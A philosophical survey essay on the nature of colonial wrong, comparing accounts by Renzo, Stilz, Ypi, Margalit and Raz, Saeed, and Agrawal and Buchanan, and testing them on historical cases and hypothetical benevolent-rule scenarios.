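Egypt is much harder to fit in. British troops occupied the country in 1882, but until 1914 it remained in law an Ottoman province with its own ruler and ministers. Britain's representative in Cairo was formally only a consul-general. In 1884 the British government said that Egyptian ministers who would not follow its advice must give up their posts. By the test of legal authority, the colonial wrong began only in December 1914, when Britain declared a protectorate, although British officials had been directing the government for thirty years. Most people would say Egypt was under colonial rule long before then.

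Renzo says he is describing the central features of the colonial wrong, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions for it, and that historians are best placed to judge the unclear cases. That is sensible for a practice as varied as colonialism. But Weltman reads him as looking for a wrong present in every colonial case, and probably one found only in colonial cases. Showing that a feature is central doesn't establish that it is present in all colonial cases or only in them.

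He could instead relax the condition and require only that the outsiders claim a right to be obeyed. Britain claimed this right in its message of 1884, so Egypt would count. But Britain had gone into Egypt partly to protect European creditors, and it is then hard to explain why a lender who insists on choosing a debtor country's finance minister should not count too. Renzo wants to exclude bribery, election-rigging and debt from his account, and critics complain that he therefore cannot explain neocolonialism, the control of formally independent countries from outside.

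### Tanganyika and the demand for sole authorship

Indirect rule also raises the question of how much of a people's law-making outsiders must control before they have taken it over. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), passed a Native Authority Ordinance that set up local governments under traditional leaders. He said he wanted a form of government the people understood, and that he hoped to begin drawing them into governing the territory.

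These hopes proved unrealistic. Under indirect rule, local rulers often answered in practice to the colonial power that had appointed them. But Renzo's argument does not depend on this failure. If colonial rule is wrong in itself, it would have wronged the people of Tanganyika even if everything had gone as Cameron wished. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with that form of colonial rule.

Renzo answers with a case of partial hypnosis. Suppose a hypnotist leaves you some control over your decisions but also shapes them significantly. You and he are then joint authors of what you do, so you are no longer governing yourself. Similarly, a law that passes partly because of how British administrators used their legal powers reflects their will as well as the people's. Renzo says that the inputs behind a people's decisions must come only from its members.

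Few modern states could meet that standard. Other European Union governments can outvote Denmark on many subjects and adopt laws that bind it. Officials from other countries therefore use legal powers to shape the law that Danes live under, yet Denmark is plainly not a colony. Renzo's formal definition is looser and doesn't require sole authorship. It says that a colonised people's inputs have no weight, or at most limited weight, in its decisions. Denmark is clearly not colonised by this definition, but Tanganyika might not have been either if Cameron's plan had succeeded in giving Africans a large say in governing the territory, even though it would still have failed the stricter standard.

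Danes voted in 1972 to join what is now the EU, and they could leave as Britain did in 2020, whereas the people of Tanganyika had never given Cameron his powers and could not take them away. Renzo can use this difference, because he regards the power to make treaties as a central part of self-determination, so a country that binds itself by treaty is exercising its authorship. How much law foreigners write then matters less than whether the people can stop them. That brings his account close to Pettit's, on which a people is free of domination if it controls the power that others have over it.

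### Assimilation in Senegal

Colonisers could also give their subjects a say in politics while controlling the views they expressed. According to Renzo, at the end of the nineteenth century France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. It also pressed chiefs to send their sons to France to train as useful helpers of French policy. Arthur Girault, who wrote the manual for training colonial administrators, explained that the French would educate "natives", give them the vote and dress them in European clothes to turn them into Frenchmen. He said that those who resisted would be "exterminated or pushed" aside.

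Renzo sees the votes of people who had gone through assimilation as another way of subjecting the colony to France. He distinguishes assimilation from ordinary coercion. A man who pretends to admire France to keep his job still has his own opinions and may vote according to them, whereas assimilation aimed to change those opinions. Renzo's most extreme example comes from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer, who described a camp at Berrouaghia during the Algerian war. Guards there made prisoners shout for hours that they did not belong to the independence movement, and then that Algeria's future was French. The guards rewarded them with food and a pause in the torture.

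A vote that came out of Berrouaghia would clearly not be the voter's own, but that was not true for everyone in Senegal. In four coastal towns, many of the Africans who could vote were Muslims who had kept their own family law and had not become Frenchmen in Girault's sense. In 1914 they helped elect Blaise Diagne, the first black African in the French parliament. The better objection is that these voters were a small minority of Senegal's people and their votes had little influence over how France ruled the rest.

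Even a thoroughly French education did not always have the effect Girault hoped for. Léopold Senghor studied in Paris, taught French to French schoolchildren and wrote poetry in the language, and in 1960 he became the first president of independent Senegal. It would be strange to say that his political decisions were France's. French schools in the same period also punished Breton children for speaking Breton, and most people would hesitate to conclude that the votes of those children's grandchildren are not the grandchildren's own. People everywhere get many of their values from institutions they did not choose. Renzo is right that a ruler can corrupt a people's decisions by reshaping the people who make them, but he needs to say when imposed values become someone's own.

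### Peoples who already had a tyrant

Many conquered peoples had no say in their government before the colonisers came. Renzo argues that a people under a tyrant still has a claim against outsiders who take over, provided that its members still want to decide together and could do so. He imagines a hypnotist's victim being taken over by a second, more powerful hypnotist. The victim was not governing himself before, but he still has the capacity to do so and an interest in doing so, and the second hypnotist therefore violates his right just as the first did.

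But if both hypnotists do the same thing, colonial rule seems to be wrong in the same way as domestic tyranny, and Renzo has not found a wrong distinctive to colonialism. He answers that a tyranny is a kind of internal malfunction. Some members of the community have far too much influence over its decisions and the rest far too little, but the decisions still belong to that community. In a colony they belong, at least partly, to another one. On his view, a tyrant violates each person's right to take part in governing their country, while a coloniser violates a people's right to settle its affairs without outside interference.

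Renzo admits that the victims may not care which of these has happened to them. He compares them to someone who has lost control of himself and doesn't care whether a hypnotist caused it or he accidentally intoxicated himself. The two cases still differ morally, because only in the first does another person take control.

A tyrant also takes control, which is a problem for Renzo's account. Renzo bases the whole value of self-determination on each person's interest in deciding together with fellow citizens, and a domestic dictator can frustrate that interest as completely as a foreign governor. If colonial rule is especially bad, it must set back some further interest, perhaps in not having one's whole people rank below another. Renzo mentions the standing of peoples in the international community but does not explain why an individual should care about it. He has shown that colonial rule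 and tyranny differ in structure, but it is less clear why the difference should matter to a peasant who has no say under either.

He can condemn benign colonial rule without appealing to any such interest. A governor who builds good schools and respects everyone's rights still makes decisions that the people should make for themselves. The governor's rule would stop being wrong in this way only if the people no longer cared about deciding together, or if they had decided to give him his powers and were free to reverse that decision.

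## Disrespect for a people's culture and competence, up to 2026

Some philosophers argue that colonial rule was wrong because it disrespected the colonized. Their view can explain why even a peasant who would have no say under any ruler might mind that colonial rule ranks the foreign governor's whole people above his own.

Colonisers disrespected both the cultures and the competence of the peoples they ruled, but not always together. Some despised a people's way of life but thought its members capable of a better one. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted India's penal code, claimed in 1835 that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. Yet he had also said that if Indians educated by the British ever demanded European institutions, it would be the proudest day in English history. French assimilation in Senegal rested on similar views. Other colonisers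 admired a culture but thought the people unfit to run their own affairs. In 1786 William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta, called Sanskrit more perfect than Greek, but he also wrote that year that Hindus were incapable of civil liberty and had to live under absolute power.

### Self-respect and the standing of a group

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) offer an explanation of why contempt for a culture harms individuals. They describe "encompassing groups", whose cultures cover many parts of life and shape the tastes, manners and career ideals of people who grow up in them. People belong to such a group because other members recognise them, not because they have achieved anything, and both members and outsiders treat membership as an important fact about who someone is. Nations, tribes and some religious groups fit this description, but novel readers usually do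 not, because someone can read novels without anyone, including herself, thinking of her as a member of a group.

People depend on their cultural group's culture for many of the activities and relationships that make their lives worthwhile, so they lose options if it decays. They also depend on the group for part of their self-respect, which suffers when the group is ridiculed. A peasant in a colony where officials mock his language therefore has a personal reason to mind this, even if no official ever speaks to him. Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests matter morally because of their value to individuals, so this explanation should satisfy a normative individualist.

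Margalit and Raz hold that self-government is valuable as a means, where a group would otherwise face persecution, neglect or contempt. They do not conclude that every encompassing group needs a state. One argument for that conclusion is that people must be able to express their membership in politics. Margalit and Raz agree, but reply that people can do this in a state they share with other groups.

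Someone has to judge whether a particular group needs independence. Mill left this kind of judgement to Britain. Margalit and Raz would prefer an impartial international tribunal, but see no prospect of one that could enforce its rulings. They therefore leave the decision to the group, whose members are best placed to know whether it can prosper without independence, and they treat the group's decision as binding even if it is mistaken.

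A group has the right only if an overwhelming and lasting majority of its members want independence and it forms a substantial majority in the territory. It must also be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone there, and its reasons must concern its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a mining province that broke away from the Congo in 1960, could not have claimed the right in order to keep its uranium for itself.

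This theory fits Ireland better than Nigeria. At independence in 1960, Nigeria contained many encompassing groups, none of them a majority of the population. On this theory, the right to decide seems to have belonged to the Yoruba, the Igbo and others in their own regions, not to Nigerians as a whole. They could have exercised it together, but few people think Britain could justifiably have refused to leave until each group had agreed. The condition about basic rights is also awkward, because it brings back a version of the readiness test that the UN General Assembly had rejected.

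### The liberal objection

Many liberals think a state should not take sides between cultures. Stilz argues that when a government privileges one nation's culture, it devalues its other citizens by implying that they lack a full stake in its institutions. She thinks it should give some public recognition to every cultural group on its territory, for example through bilingual schools and an official history that includes them all. If so, a colonised people cannot claim independence in order to give its own culture the privileged place that the metropole's had. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, for example, parliament made Sinhala the only official language in 1956, eight years after independence. The Tamil-speaking minority then had much the same complaint against the new state as Sinhalese speakers had had against the British.

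The objection counts at least as strongly against colonial governments, since most privileged the culture of a small ruling minority. But it does not rule out a metropole that treats all the cultures under its rule alike. Margalit and Raz also see nothing wrong in principle with a state of several nations. They add that a group that wrongly believes it is despised suffers many of the harms of real contempt. If nobody can correct the belief, the members' feelings still count in favour of self-government. Stilz would reach a similar result for a different reason, since she gives weight to a people's lasting alienation whatever its cause.

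### When a culture is imposed

Butt places cultural imposition beside domination and exploitation, and gives several motives for it, including belief in the coloniser's superiority, the wish to spread a religion, and the usefulness of a shared culture for keeping control. According to Moore, Tan independently drew up the same list in *Colonialism, Reparations and Global Justice* (2007).

Explaining what is wrong with cultural imposition is harder if we set aside the force that colonisers used. Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families, and Canadian residential schools forbade them to speak their own languages. These policies plainly violated their liberty, and anyone can condemn them without a theory of culture. Moore asks what we should think if the colonisers' ideas spread without force and some of them were good. An idea that came from a conqueror is not necessarily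 parochial, and hardly anyone now regrets that the Romans spread the rule of law, though she adds that this may be because their victims did not write the histories.

She answers that colonisers treated their own ideas with respect and belittled those of the colonised. She also thinks that when one people is politically and economically subordinate to another, we should count changes in its culture as imposed, even if nobody used force.

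The Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy is a difficult case for Moore's rule. In 1823 he protested against a British plan for a Sanskrit college in Calcutta and asked the government to teach Indians mathematics, chemistry and anatomy instead. Under the rule, the education he asked for would have been an imposition, but calling it that seems to disregard his judgement in the name of respecting his culture. The rule makes more sense when applied to Indians collectively. Whatever Roy wanted, Indians had no way of deciding together what their schools should teach, and knowing English later became the way to get a government job. But that complaint is about control over the schools, so cultural imposition makes domination worse but is not clearly a separate wrong.

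Colonisers did not always impose their culture. Under indirect rule the British often upheld local custom, or what they took to be local custom, because it made governing cheaper. Butt can accept this because he is describing what colonialism was usually like, not defining it. In *Historical Justice in Post-colonial Contexts*, he treats domination as the key to what makes a relationship colonial, and cultural imposition as important for working out what former colonial powers now owe. Money may make up for stolen rubber, but it seems the wrong remedy for contempt. Butt has suggested that including non-Western voices in academic work on colonialism is part of righting the wrong. Metz's *Principles for compensating the epistemic injustices of colonialism* (2025) takes up a related question about knowledge that colonisers dismissed.

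### People whose knowledge did not count

Saeed thinks theories about land and political power start too late, because they already picture the colonised as people the colonisers could have dealt with fairly. He argues that colonisers first had to deny that these people knew anything that deserved to count as law or government. He builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a jury discounts a witness's evidence because he is black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that a marginalised group would need to make its experience understood. Saeed thinks colonialism went further than either, because the colonisers founded whole institutions on the denial of colonised people's knowledge.

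The clearest example is the doctrine of *terra nullius*, or land belonging to no one. Aboriginal Australians had rules about who could hunt where and who was responsible for each place. British officials had to assume that these rules were not laws in order to treat the continent as legally empty. As late as 1919 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the colonies, held that some tribes were so low in social organisation that their ideas of rights could not be reconciled with those of civilised society. Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine only in 1992, in the *Mabo* case.

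Colonisers could also respect a people's law without respecting the people who knew it. British courts in India applied Hindu law to Hindus in matters such as inheritance, and relied on Hindu scholars to explain it. Jones thought these scholars invented rules to suit whoever paid them, so he learned Sanskrit and began compiling a digest that British judges could use to check the scholars' claims.

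Saeed claims that this epistemic wrong is both distinctive of colonialism and the foundation of its other wrongs. He attributes colonialism itself to the desire for wealth, markets and power, but argues that these desires could so readily produce massacre and enslavement only because people already thought of others as less than fully human. This would also explain why wrongs persisted after independence. Saeed's examples include apartheid in South Africa and the way many former colonies treat their minorities.

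One difficulty is that contempt often came after the crime. The historian Eric Williams, who later led Trinidad and Tobago to independence, argued in 1944 that racism was a consequence of slavery, not its cause. Something similar happened in Australia. In 1768 the Admiralty instructed James Cook to take possession of land he found "with the Consent of the Natives", which assumed that they could give it. Cook claimed the east coast two years later without asking them. The courts only later developed the doctrine that there had been no law there to respect, which protected what Britain had already taken. Saeed could plausibly reply that a belief that excuses one theft makes the next one easier. But then the contempt and the thefts strengthened each other, and it is unclear why the contempt should count as the foundation.

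This wrong also occurs outside colonies. Saeed accepts that women, migrants and religious minorities suffer epistemic injustice in many societies. He says colonialism differs in how deeply its institutions depended on denying people's competence, but slavery in the independent United States depended on it just as much.

### Treating adults as minors

Agrawal and Buchanan hold that the fundamental wrong was regarding colonised people as incapable of managing their own affairs, in effect giving them the status of children or of adults with a serious mental disability. They call this the non-autonomy assumption. They think it was more basic than the denial of self-government, because people thought unable to run their own lives will hardly seem able to run a country. They also argue that it grounded or made possible what they see as the other most serious wrongs of colonialism, severe economic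 injustice and humiliation.

For example, many Osage people in Oklahoma were rich in the 1920s because there was oil under their land. Congress restricted the income of those whom officials had not certified as competent, and local courts appointed white guardians to manage their money. Many guardians stole it. The theft depended on a legal status that adults had only because others assumed they could not look after themselves. This assumption is linked even more directly to humiliation. When Europeans in Africa called their adult servants "boy", the insult was in treating a man as a child.

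In other cases the assumption seems to explain less. Leopold's officials in the Congo took hostages because they wanted rubber, and they would have wanted it just as much if they had thought the villagers competent. Weltman complains that Agrawal and Buchanan's definition of a fundamental wrong is hard to interpret because it joins its two parts with "and/or". On his most charitable reading, they mean that the assumption was supposed to make the other wrongs legitimate. It would then have to serve only as an excuse, not as anyone's motive. Leopold did present his rule as a humanitarian mission.

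Reading the assumption as an excuse makes the theory more plausible but raises a problem about cynical rulers. Suppose one governor sincerely believes his subjects are like children and governs them carefully for their own good, while another knows they could govern themselves and rules them for profit. If the fundamental wrong is a belief about the colonised, only the sincere governor commits it, but the cynical one seems worse. Mill also thought worse of the rulers he called selfish usurpers.

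Agrawal and Buchanan could answer that the wrong lies in the status colonisers gave people, not in what the colonisers privately thought. The cynic treats his subjects as minors, whatever he believes. But on this reading, taking away a people's power to govern themselves is already one way of treating them as minors. The account is then much closer to those of Stilz and Renzo. It differs from them mainly in covering private life as well as politics, as with the Osage and their money.

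### Neocolonialism and internal colonialism

Agrawal and Buchanan also argue that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo cannot make sense of neocolonialism or of internal colonialism, which is the colonial treatment of a group inside a state. According to Africa Is Country's *How to think about colonialism* (2023), leaders of newly independent countries, such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Julius Nyerere of Tanganyika, were already complaining of neocolonialism at independence, meaning that their countries were politically free but still economically dependent on the former colonial powers. It is hard to see how the wrong of colonialism could continue after independence if that wrong was the loss of self-government. Its survival is easier to explain if the wrong was a failure to regard weaker peoples as equals, since Agrawal and Buchanan trace that failure to inequalities of power that still exist.

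This criticism works against Renzo, but it is too strong against Ypi, who condemns both the dependence of some former colonies on France and the unequal position of groups once forced into a state. Republicans, whom Agrawal and Buchanan do not single out for criticism, can easily explain why neocolonialism is wrong. Chan and Patten discuss it as a kind of political domination, in which strong states have objectionable influence over weak ones, usually to exploit them. This can happen even if nobody thinks the weaker people are childish.

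The non-autonomy assumption may still explain why similar treatment can be more insulting in one place than in another. In 1976 Britain borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and had to cut public spending in return. Many people in Britain found this embarrassing, but few thought the lenders doubted that the British could govern themselves. A government in a former colony that accepts similar terms has more reason to suspect its lenders of such doubt. A theory of domination could easily leave out this complaint about the lenders' attitude, which is separate from any complaint about their power.

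### Different questions

Weltman's 2026 reply to Agrawal and Buchanan begins with their reading of their opponents, Ypi, Stilz and Renzo. Agrawal and Buchanan notice that many non-colonial regimes also exclude people from power, and infer that these three philosophers cannot have been looking for a wrong unique to colonialism. They conclude that the three must have meant the fundamental wrong, or the most serious of the wrongs that derive from it. Weltman points out that the three could have been looking for a wrong present in every colonial case, whether or not it also occurs elsewhere. Leaving out humiliation does not make an account of that wrong fail.

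He seems to be right about this. Agrawal and Buchanan can still argue that their rivals do not explain how the wrongs of colonialism fit together, but their rivals never claimed to explain this.

Weltman adds that benign colonial rule would presumably not involve the non-autonomy assumption. This is much less clear, because a government that rules people for their own good without asking them usually has to suppose that they would govern themselves worse. The assumption fits the civilising mission better than it fits a campaign of plunder.

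### Virginia, Algeria and Korea

Weltman's main objection is that some terrible and typical cases of colonialism did not begin with the assumption. He gives three examples.

In 1606 James I chartered a colony in Virginia, from which he wanted a fifth of any gold and silver and a fifteenth of any copper. He let the colonists mint coins for trade with the inhabitants, and Weltman infers from this that the English saw them as rational people who could bargain. As Weltman notes, the charter also calls them "Infidels and Savages", in a clause where James hoped the colonists would in time bring them "to human Civility, and to a settled and quiet Government". James evidently thought they had no such government already, and he could have thought this while also regarding them as capable traders. The colonists' conduct was more mixed, since in 1608 they held a coronation for Powhatan, the most powerful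 chief in the region, that treated him as a king but also as a subordinate of James.

France invaded Algeria in 1830 after the dey, who governed Algiers under the Ottoman Empire, had hit the French consul in a quarrel over debts. Weltman argues that the French would hardly have been so insulted by a blow from someone they considered childlike. This shows at most what they thought of the dey, not of the people he ruled. There is better evidence for Weltman's conclusion. When Algiers surrendered, the French commander promised to respect the inhabitants' religion, property and trade, and in 1837 France made a treaty with the emir Abd el-Kader that left him in control of much of the interior. These were dealings with people whom the French thought capable of governing. The French army nonetheless committed atrocities in these years, and in 1845 it suffocated hundreds of people sheltering in caves.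 The rules that most clearly treated Muslim Algerians as legal inferiors, such as those that let administrators punish them without trial, came later.

*Korea.* Weltman says that Japan took Korea mainly to protect itself and to gain standing among the powers, and that the colonial government treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens, which annoyed Japanese settlers who saw them as barbarians. He is probably right about the motives, but treating people as potential citizens is compatible with the non-autonomy assumption, just as children can be seen as potential adults who are not yet autonomous. In 1905, Japan forced Korea to accept a protectorate under an agreement that was to last until Korea had "attained national strength", and Japan was to judge when that was. After Japan annexed the country in 1910, its officials often justified unequal treatment by saying that Koreans had not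 yet reached a high enough level of civilisation.

The evidence therefore supports Weltman more on what drove colonisers than on how they justified themselves. Since he reads Agrawal and Buchanan as talking about justification, Virginia and Korea do not help him much. Algeria does, because even one such case shows that colonisers could commit some of the worst wrongs without first deciding that their victims were incapable. Agrawal and Buchanan could reply that France was still fighting a war of conquest in the 1830s and came to assume that Algerians were incapable once its rule was settled. They do not appear to have answered him in print.

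### Could colonial rule be respectful?

Nigel Biggar, an Oxford theologian who has written a partial defence of the British Empire, thinks colonisers could look down on a culture without disrespecting its members. In a passage in the University of Sussex's *On Colonialism* (2023), a critic's reply to him, he argues that someone can regard parts of another person's culture as inferior and still recognise that person's equal human potential to learn and grow. In a letter to The Irish Times (2023), he claimed that biological racism never displaced the Christian belief that all races are equal in this potential.

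Biggar is right that the two attitudes are different, as Macaulay's case shows. But the non-autonomy assumption is about what people can do now, so a coloniser who believes in equal potential can make it as easily as a racist can. Mill believed in equal potential and still made the assumption, just as a teacher believes in her pupils' potential and still decides what they will do all day.

A respectful colonial ruler would have to believe that the people he ruled could already govern themselves, and rule them anyway. He could do so for strategic reasons. In a 1954 debate about Cyprus, a British minister told Parliament that some territories could never expect full independence. Britain wanted to keep Cyprus as a military base, and it could want that without having a low opinion of Cypriots. Suppose the governor of such an island speaks its languages, funds its schools and theatres, leaves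 its courts to local judges, and says publicly that the islanders are as capable of self-government as anyone in London. He still refuses them self-government because his country needs the harbour.

This governor imposes no culture, so Butt and Tan could object only to his domination and to any exploitation. Margalit and Raz could not object to ridicule or neglect. But if the islanders overwhelmingly want independence, Margalit and Raz could still say that he violates the islanders' right, because the decision is theirs. Saeed could object that the governor denies the islanders an equal claim to decide on their own rule, which Saeed counts as part of the epistemic wrong. But the governor does not doubt what they know, so "epistemic" seems the wrong word. If the non-autonomy assumption is a belief, the governor does not hold it, and Agrawal and Buchanan would have to explain in some other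 way what he does wrong.

Most of the islanders would probably feel insulted all the same. If a man praises his wife's skill with money but locks away her bank card, his praise does not show her respect. Valentini's idea is that rulers show disrespect when they ignore procedures a people accepts. This explains the insult well because it depends on what the governor does, not on his opinion of the islanders. But on this view, the insult comes from his taking a decision that was not his to take. To explain why it was not his, we need an account of the islanders' claim to govern themselves, which Agrawal and Buchanan thought less basic than disrespect.

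## Which accounts condemn colonial rule that benefits the ruled

The governor who praises his islanders but keeps their harbour does them little good. Foreign rule is harder to object to when it leaves people much better off than they would be on their own.

Suppose country A rules V, a smaller country of ten million people. Under A, people in V live to 70 on average, compared with 62 under self-rule. They also earn 50% more than they would under self-rule, and crime is far rarer. A respects their basic rights. Unless otherwise stated, most of them would still rather govern themselves. The benefits are stipulated, so the case is not evidence for or against any real colony.

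1. *No vote.* A's officials govern V, and V's people have no vote in either country.
2. *Annexed with votes.* A took V by force and made it a province. V's people are now full citizens with equal votes, though A's people outnumber them.
3. *Later affirmed.* Two generations after that annexation, nine in ten people in V affirm the union.
4. *Tyranny replaced.* A overthrew a dictator who was murdering his subjects. V's people welcomed A, which governs them without elections.
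5. *Unused veto.* V's people elect their own parliament and government. A supplies the money and protection behind V's gains and may strike down any law V passes, but it has never done so.
6. *Famine treaty.* V's elected government accepted A's rule in return for food when the alternative was famine. A had not caused the famine. The treaty gives V's people no vote and no way out.

The two annexation versions may not count as colonial rule, but they separate the complaint about votes from the complaint about consent.

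The table shows whether each account implies that A's rule is at least pro tanto wrong. "Silent" means the facts as stated do not settle the matter, and "divided" means defenders of the account would disagree. Most entries are inferences, since these authors seldom discuss cases exactly like these.

| Account | No vote | Annexed with votes | Later affirmed | Tyranny replaced | Unused veto | Famine treaty |
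|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | *Divided* | *Divided* | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | *Divided* |
| Democratic | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | *Divided* | Wrong |
| Ypi | Wrong | Wrong | No longer wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stilz | Wrong | Wrong | No longer wrong | Not wrong | *Silent* | Wrong |
| Republican | Wrong | *Divided* | *Divided* | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
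| Renzo | Wrong | Wrong | No longer wrong | Wrong | *Silent* | *Divided* |
| Agrawal and Buchanan | *Silent* | *Silent* | Not wrong | *Silent* | *Silent* | *Silent* |
| Sceptics | *Divided* | *Divided* | Not wrong | *Divided* | Not wrong | *Divided* |

A pure instrumentalist would answer "not wrong" in every column, because A protects basic rights. The instrumental row is divided because Buchanan's earlier theory also requires elections where a society can hold them and forbids overthrowing a legitimate state. The republican row uses Pettit's definition of domination, not Lovett's.

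Agrawal and Buchanan's account mostly leaves open whether A's rule is wrong, because it depends on whether A regards V's people as incapable of managing their own affairs, and we cannot infer that from the benefits. V might do worse alone because it is landlocked and short of capital, and A could know this without thinking V's people incompetent. But Agrawal and Buchanan add that their "nonautonomy assumption" could also be called the inferior status assumption. If the wrong lies in the status A gives V's people, whatever A believes about them, the account could condemn A's rule wherever they have no vote.

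The sceptics disagree about denying people the vote. Valentini objects to any government that denies people equal status, whether or not it is foreign. Weltman would object only if the results were unjust, so his verdict depends on whether justice includes having a vote. They also disagree about the annexation. Valentini holds that a takeover cannot be wrong if it makes a society more just, but higher earnings and longer lives do not necessarily make it more just. She thinks normative individualists could reasonably disagree about whether taking over V would be wrong if V was poor but already reasonably just.

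### Whether a bad beginning still matters

The laws and votes are the same in both versions of the annexation, and only people's attitudes have changed. A democrat who cares about equal votes sees nothing wrong in either. Stilz thinks the union is wrong until V's people come to affirm it. Ypi's verdict is similar, but she also requires that the conquest no longer affect how V's people fare. Suppose they support the union but still do its worst-paid work because settlers from A took the best land two generations ago. Ypi would still object, while Stilz would have no complaint about the union itself.

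If people's later support can remedy the wrong of a conquest, a conqueror has a reason to wait for it. The benefits of its rule may even win that support. Stilz can accept this as long as people are free to dissent, and it seems reasonable for a government to earn support by governing well. Renzo would ask whether A had used its schools to teach V's children to want what A wanted. That is a fair question, but people who have heard separatists make their case and still prefer the union have surely decided for themselves.

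A republican worries instead that, although nine in ten now favour the union, A's majority could keep them in it if they changed their minds. A could meet this objection by giving V a right to leave, and A would give up very little by doing so while the support lasted. That would probably satisfy most republicans.

The remaining tenth of V's people number about a million. Stilz gives them a pro tanto claim to govern their region if they live together in one and have their own representative institutions, even though the union has made them richer. She gives them no claim to a state if they live scattered across the country.

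### Whether a welcome is a decision

In her comparison with a second forced marriage, Ypi doesn't say how the woman feels about the new husband. If the woman were delighted, the comparison would count much less against A, because Ypi treats consent only as a sign of what someone wants and would accept a better sign. A free and general welcome might therefore remove Ypi's objection to how A's rule began, but it would not remove her objection to the terms of that rule while A governs without elections.

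Someone trapped in a burning house is glad when firemen break down the door, but doesn't expect them to stay. Similarly, people who cheer the soldiers who end a massacre have accepted a rescue, but have not necessarily agreed to be governed.

Renzo would usually condemn A for taking over from the dictator, but he allows that a regime may be too brutal for his argument to apply. If people can no longer cooperate even minimally, they do not form a group agent, though they may still have a right to become one. So A may not be taking over anyone's decisions at first. If people then start to organise and A keeps governing in their place, A wrongs them.

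On Stilz's theory, A's rule is acceptable while the ruled welcome it and becomes a pro tanto wrong when they stop, even if A changes nothing. Similarly, a guest can begin to wrong his host without changing his behaviour, if he stays after the host wants him to leave.

Instrumentalists and Valentini can say that A's removal of the dictator made V more just. This is a good defence of the invasion but a weaker one of A's rule ten years later, because by then the alternative is poorer but peaceful self-government. An instrumentalist can still point to the extra eight years of life, but can no longer appeal to the dictator's murders.

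### A veto that nobody has used

Suppose A can strike down laws passed by V's parliament but has struck down none of the four hundred passed so far. An instrumentalist would find no effect to object to, but a republican would still object that A is V's master, even if a kind one.

Renzo's account is harder to apply here. A's veto is lawful, so V has no right against it, and this meets one of his two conditions for the colonial wrong. But V's own people have proposed and voted for all of V's laws, so it is not clear that A controls anything.

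Now suppose V's members of parliament want to tax A's mining companies, but drop the bill because they expect A to veto it. If this is like giving in to a threat, Renzo would call dropping the bill V's own decision. But someone who faces a threat can defy it and take the consequences, whereas V's parliament cannot make a bill law if A vetoes it. The veto is therefore closer to control than to coercion, and Renzo could extend his account to condemn it without giving up anything important.

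The mining bill is also a problem for the instrumentalist, because A's veto changed V's laws even though A never used it. The veto would have no effect only if nobody in V ever took it into account.

Ypi would object that V has no veto over A's laws. She says that dealings between formally independent states can also deny one side equal terms, and that when they do, they differ only in degree from the dealings of the East India companies. On her view, A could remedy this by giving up its veto or giving V a matching one. Democratic theorists would disagree with one another about the case. V's citizens are equal to one another, so nobody is a second-class citizen in V. But A's voters have some influence over V's laws through the government they elect, while V's voters have none over A's.

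### Whether need spoils an agreement

Only in the famine treaty version does V's own elected government agree to A's rule. For Renzo, the treaty is V's own decision in the same sense that accepting a harsh loan to avoid bankruptcy would be. But V's government signed away the power to make later decisions, and someone who agrees to be hypnotized is not the author of everything he does under hypnosis. A defender of Renzo's account could stress either point, so the table marks the account as divided on the treaty.

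For Stilz, a starving country's signature is weak evidence of what its people affirm, because they lack secure subsistence. The remedy is to ask them again when they have enough to eat, and in this case most of them want their own government back.

Ypi points out that many historical treaties came from dependence that Europeans had created by introducing alcohol, and guns that set off arms races between neighbouring tribes. A, by contrast, did not create V's hunger, so it could say that it took advantage of nobody and saved millions of lives.

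But a bargain can help someone and still exploit him. *On Relational Injustice*, an article in the Journal of Practical Ethics about whether colonialism could be wrong even if it did more good than harm, uses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's idea of "mutually advantageous exploitation", which leaves both sides better off. The article applies this idea to someone who gains from being mistreated, but it also fits the treaty. If a man sells a dying traveller water for everything she owns, she is better off than if he had walked past, but he has still wronged her.

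Whether A exploited V depends on what A had to control in order to feed V. If A could have just sent grain, then the grain saved V, and rule over V was what A took in exchange. If food would have reached people only if A ran the ports and granaries, A had a good reason to run them until the famine ended. Neither case gives A a reason to govern the whole country indefinitely.

### What a benefit can do to a wrong

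People often say that the good A does "makes up for" ruling V against its will. This can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart in a case where one person helps another without being asked.

Suppose Maya collapses at home and her neighbour Owen breaks down her door to get her to hospital. She would want him to, and he has no way of asking her. Breaking in would usually wrong her, but in these circumstances it doesn't, so Owen needs no excuse.

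Suppose instead that a child is badly hurt in the street while Maya is away, and Owen breaks in to use her telephone. He does the right thing, but he should still repair the door and explain himself to Maya. The child's need outweighs the wrong he does to Maya, but that wrong remains.

Finally, suppose Owen guesses Maya's banking password, moves her savings to a better account and makes her £5,000. He has still wronged her, and nothing justified it, since he could have asked. The gain doesn't cancel or outweigh the wrong, but it does mean she has no financial loss for him to repay. He owes her an apology and must stay out of her account. She may keep the money and doesn't owe him a fee. In 1886 the English judge Charles Bowen stated the legal rule that nobody can force liabilities on people behind their backs.

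Benefits could cancel the wrong of A's rule only if V's people would want that rule and A could not ask them. Both conditions might hold for a few weeks after the fall of a murderous dictator. They do not hold in the version where V's people have no vote, because those people have said that they want to govern themselves. An instrumentalist thinks A did no wrong in the first place, so there is nothing for the benefits to cancel.

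It is more plausible that benefits could outweigh the wrong. Ypi allows that better institutions might "offset" the wrong of imposing them, but says the relation would be "no less wrong", so "offset" must mean outweigh. Even if the benefits did outweigh the wrong, A would have to show that V could not get them in a less objectionable way, such as through aid, trade or hired advisers. The comparison with self-rule does not show this, because it leaves out self-rule with A's help.

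The size of the benefit matters too. Eight extra years of life might justify rule that eight extra weeks would not, but none of these accounts sets a threshold. An author can therefore, like Ypi, call A's rule wrong in itself and leave open whether A should go on ruling.

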